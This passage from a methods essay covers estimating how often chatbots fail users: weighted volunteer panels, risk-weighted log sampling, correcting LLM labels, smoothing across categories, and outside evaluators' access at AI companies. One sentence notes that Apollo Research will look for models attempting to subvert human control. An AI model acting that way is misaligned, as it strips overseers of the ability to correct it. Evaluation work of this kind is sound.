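|---|---|---|
| None | 1,370 | Unlimited |
| 1 point | 650 | 1,240 |
| 2 points | 250 | 310 |
| 3 points | 125 | 138 |
| 6 points | 34 | 34 |

An evaluator who could collect 200 random conversations should prefer the panel of 2,000 only if the panel's remaining bias is below 2.3 points. The limit falls to 1.3 points with 500 random conversations and to 0.6 points with 1,000. Pew's best weighted opt-in samples in 2016 were still off by 6 points on average. Errors may be smaller for a failure rate of 14.5% than for questions such as turnout, but few evaluators could show that theirs are below 2 points.

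### Sampling a provider's traffic

A company that keeps logs can draw a random sample of conversations for little more than the cost of scoring them. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used a similar method every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

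Such posts are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest instead makes a post's chance of selection, $p_j$, roughly proportional to its number of views, $C_j$, times a risk score from a safety model. The estimate then divides by that chance:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j/p_j}{\sum_j C_j/p_j}$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Because the company knows every $p_j$, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

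Suppose a serious failure occurs in 1,000 of one million conversations with the invented chatbot, and a filter flags 100,000 conversations that include 800 of the failures. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain two failures on average. A sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain about eight, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would fall from 0.071 to 0.051 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction with a simple random sample would require nearly doubling its size. Precision improves less than the number of failures found because each failure in the unflagged sample still represents 900 conversations in the estimate.

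At Pinterest, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, they made the intervals 46% narrower, but relying on them too heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as the plain scores did.

A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, which lets the company detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. If the usual level were 0.1%, the company could detect a rise to about 0.106%. These figures assume that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat them as a best case and check them against past data.

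For rare events, the labels can matter more than the sampling. If the model catches a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless posts, the measured rate is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. With a true rate of 0.1%, $r$ at 90% and $f$ at only 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. The company can recover the true rate as

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f},$$

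but it needs a good estimate of $f$. If people checked 10,000 harmless posts, they would find about ten false alarms, give or take three. The checked posts should also come from the same random design, because error rates may differ between popular and obscure posts.

Pinterest's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports would be a poor substitute for the random sample. A chatbot company could apply the same formulas to conversations, though conversations are more private than posts and the logs leave out some users. For example, OpenAI does not keep the prompts or responses of some business API customers, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*.

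### Smoothing results across categories

A company may also want a failure rate for each kind of conversation. Even a large random sample then leaves few labels in each category. Kawano, Li and Parker combine each category's own estimate, $z_i$, with a prediction, $m_i$, from a regression fitted to all the categories:

$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,m_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

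Here $d_i$ is the variance of the category's own estimate, and $\sigma$ measures how far categories typically differ from the regression's predictions. Suppose a category's own failure rate is 20%, the regression predicts 12%, and $\sigma$ is 3 points. If the category's standard error is 4 points, $\gamma_i$ is 0.36 and the result is 14.9%. If the standard error is 1 point, $\gamma_i$ is 0.9 and the result is 19.2%.

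The researchers first used automated predictions to correct each category's estimate, with a method related to prediction-powered inference, and then smoothed the results. They tested this on two datasets in which they knew every outcome, using a random 10% of the labels each time.

| Typical error for one category | Accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of benchmark task | User satisfaction in 63 categories of PRISM (scale of 1 to 100) |
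|---|---|---|
| Category's own labels | 8.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Corrected with predictions | 7.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Corrected and smoothed | 5.9 points | 1.5 points |

In the quarter of PRISM categories with the least precise estimates, the 95% intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7. On the benchmark, interval coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

Most of the improvement came from informative predictors. On the benchmark, these were the success rates of earlier models on the same questions. On PRISM, they were an automated judge's scores and features such as reply length. Pulling the benchmark categories toward a common average without predictors barely helped. The researchers also devised a cross-validation score for choosing between estimators using only the sample. In the PRISM example, it ranked all seven estimators correctly.

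None of this corrects a biased sample. The same researchers simulated samples in which well-liked answers were less likely to be included, and the results led them to recommend probability sampling for such evaluations.

### Access for embedded evaluators

Some AI companies began to admit outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that METR's six researchers get internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Whether the researchers can sample users' conversations would then depend on what those teams can see. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove customer data. METR then couldn't quote conversations but might still be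 able to publish a failure rate.

OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work focuses on models "during training and internal use", according to the company's description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). None of these assignments is to measure how often ChatGPT fails its users.

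The fourth assessor, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, has unusually detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, safety documents, and transcripts of past training and evaluation runs. It does not list access to user traffic. Transluce can ask for more and plans to publish which requests OpenAI declined.

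Critics told NPR that the assessors' access was too narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The company could also restrict what outside evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. An outside estimate of a failure rate would reveal fewer technical secrets, but readers would still find it hard to judge the estimate if the company removed details of which conversations were eligible for the sample.

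### Options without log access

An outside evaluator can recruit people from a panel that a survey organisation chose at random and ask them to donate their chat histories. At the 21% donation rate in the study of Character.AI users, the roughly 2,200 ChatGPT users in a survey of 5,000 adults would donate about 460 histories.

Refusals can bring the bias back. Suppose 25% of invited users agree to donate when their sampled conversation failed, and 20% agree when it didn't. The donors' failure rate would be 17.5% instead of 14.5%, again an error of 3 points. The evaluator at least has survey answers from the people who refuse, and can use them to weight the donors.

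Another option is to replay public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. An automated judge then checked these replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Because Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, they could compare the results with rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

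The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 3.6, or 4.0 when the judge couldn't see the models' private reasoning, which an outsider's judge usually can't. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour, mostly involving tools and long tasks, as for the rest. In ordinary chat, predictions within a factor of 4 are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but they are far too rough for the invented chatbot, where the range would run from 3.6% to 58%.

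### Adding a small random sample to a panel

Suppose an evaluator has the weighted panel of 2,000, with a standard error of 0.95 points, and also manages to score 200 random conversations, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between the panel's estimate, $P$, and the random sample's, $R$, is an estimate of the panel's bias. Subtracting all of it gives

$$P - (P - R) = R,$$

so the evaluator ends up with the random sample's estimate and its full standard error. The panel has contributed nothing.

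To gain from the panel, the evaluator has to correct only part of the difference. If the bias $b$ were known only in size, not direction, the best compromise would be

$$\hat\theta = wP + (1-w)R, \qquad w = \frac{V_R}{V_R + V_P + b^2},$$

where $V_R$ and $V_P$ are the two variances. In practice the evaluator has to estimate $b^2$ too, for example as $(P-R)^2 - V_P - V_R$, or zero if that is negative.

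| Panel's true bias (invented) | Typical error, random sample alone | Panel alone | Combined, size of bias known | Combined, size of bias estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 point | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 points | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 points | 2.5 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Combining the samples helps when the panel has little bias. At 3 points of bias it no longer helps, and at 6 points the combined estimate is worse than the random sample alone, though still much better than the panel alone. This happens because the random sample's 200 conversations are too few to estimate the bias well. For example, if the panel gives 17.5% and the random sample gives 15.0%, the gap of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.7. The formula then estimates the bias as zero, gives the panel 87% of the weight and returns a combined estimate of 17.2%.

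A safer way to use the volunteers is to train an automated judge on their labels, run it on a large random set of conversations, and correct the resulting estimate with the 200 random labels. If the volunteers are unusual, the judge can be less accurate, but the correction keeps the estimate unbiased. With a judge as good as the one in the earlier example, the 200 labels would give the same precision as about 310 random labels alone, and the standard error would fall from 2.5 to 2.0 points. This method requires access to many conversations, so it suits a provider better than an outsider.

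### Matching the design to access, outcome and budget

The sample sizes in the table are rough guides for a system like the invented chatbot.

| Access | Outcome | Budget | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Common failures | A few hundred human labels | Simple random sample |
| Logs | Rare, serious failures | Thousands of automated labels, plus human checks | Random sample that favours risky conversations, with design weights |
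| Logs | Rates for many categories | Several thousand labels | Random sample, smoothed across categories |
| Account list, but no conversations | Satisfaction, or other things only users can report | A survey with reminders | Random sample of users, weighted for non-response |
| Randomly recruited survey panel | Common failures | Payment for several hundred histories | Donated histories, weighted for refusals |
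| Volunteers and a small random sample | Common failures | About 200 random conversations | Random sample as the main result, combined estimate beside it |
| Volunteers only | Common failures | Small | Weighted panel, with a range for hidden selection |
| Volunteers only | Rare failures | Any | Description of the cases found, with no population rate |

A weighted panel is easier to defend for comparing failure rates than for estimating a single rate. If an update lowers the failure rate among the same volunteers from 20% to 15%, much of the selection bias may cancel, but not if the update mainly helps the kind of people who volunteer.

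### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI implementation to which a result applies. Readers of a weighted panel result also need to know how the evaluator made the panel resemble that population. The table shows what a report on the invented chatbot might contain.

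| Item | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average over all one million users of the share of conversations that fail; one version, one month |
| Panel | 2,000 volunteers from an invitation in the app; number of people who saw it; number who dropped out |
| Reference sample | 1,000 users drawn at random from the account list; response rate; groups left out |
| Shared variables | Light or heavy use, from the same question in both samples |
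| Spread of the weights | From 214 to 1,167; effective sample size 1,135; no trimming |
| Estimates | 20.5% before weighting; 14.5% after, with a 95% interval from 12.6% to 16.4% |
| Benchmark error | 13% of the weighted panel reported a bad answer last month, against 12% in company records |
| Hidden selection | 8.0% if users with a failed conversation were twice as likely to join as similar users; 24.7% if they were half as likely |

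The last two rows matter most and are the easiest to leave out. The 95% interval is less than 4 points wide, while the range for hidden selection is almost 17 points wide. The benchmark helps the reader judge how much of that range is plausible. Here it suggests that users with bad experiences were only slightly more likely to join the panel, as long as reporting a bad answer is a reasonable proxy for having a failed conversation.
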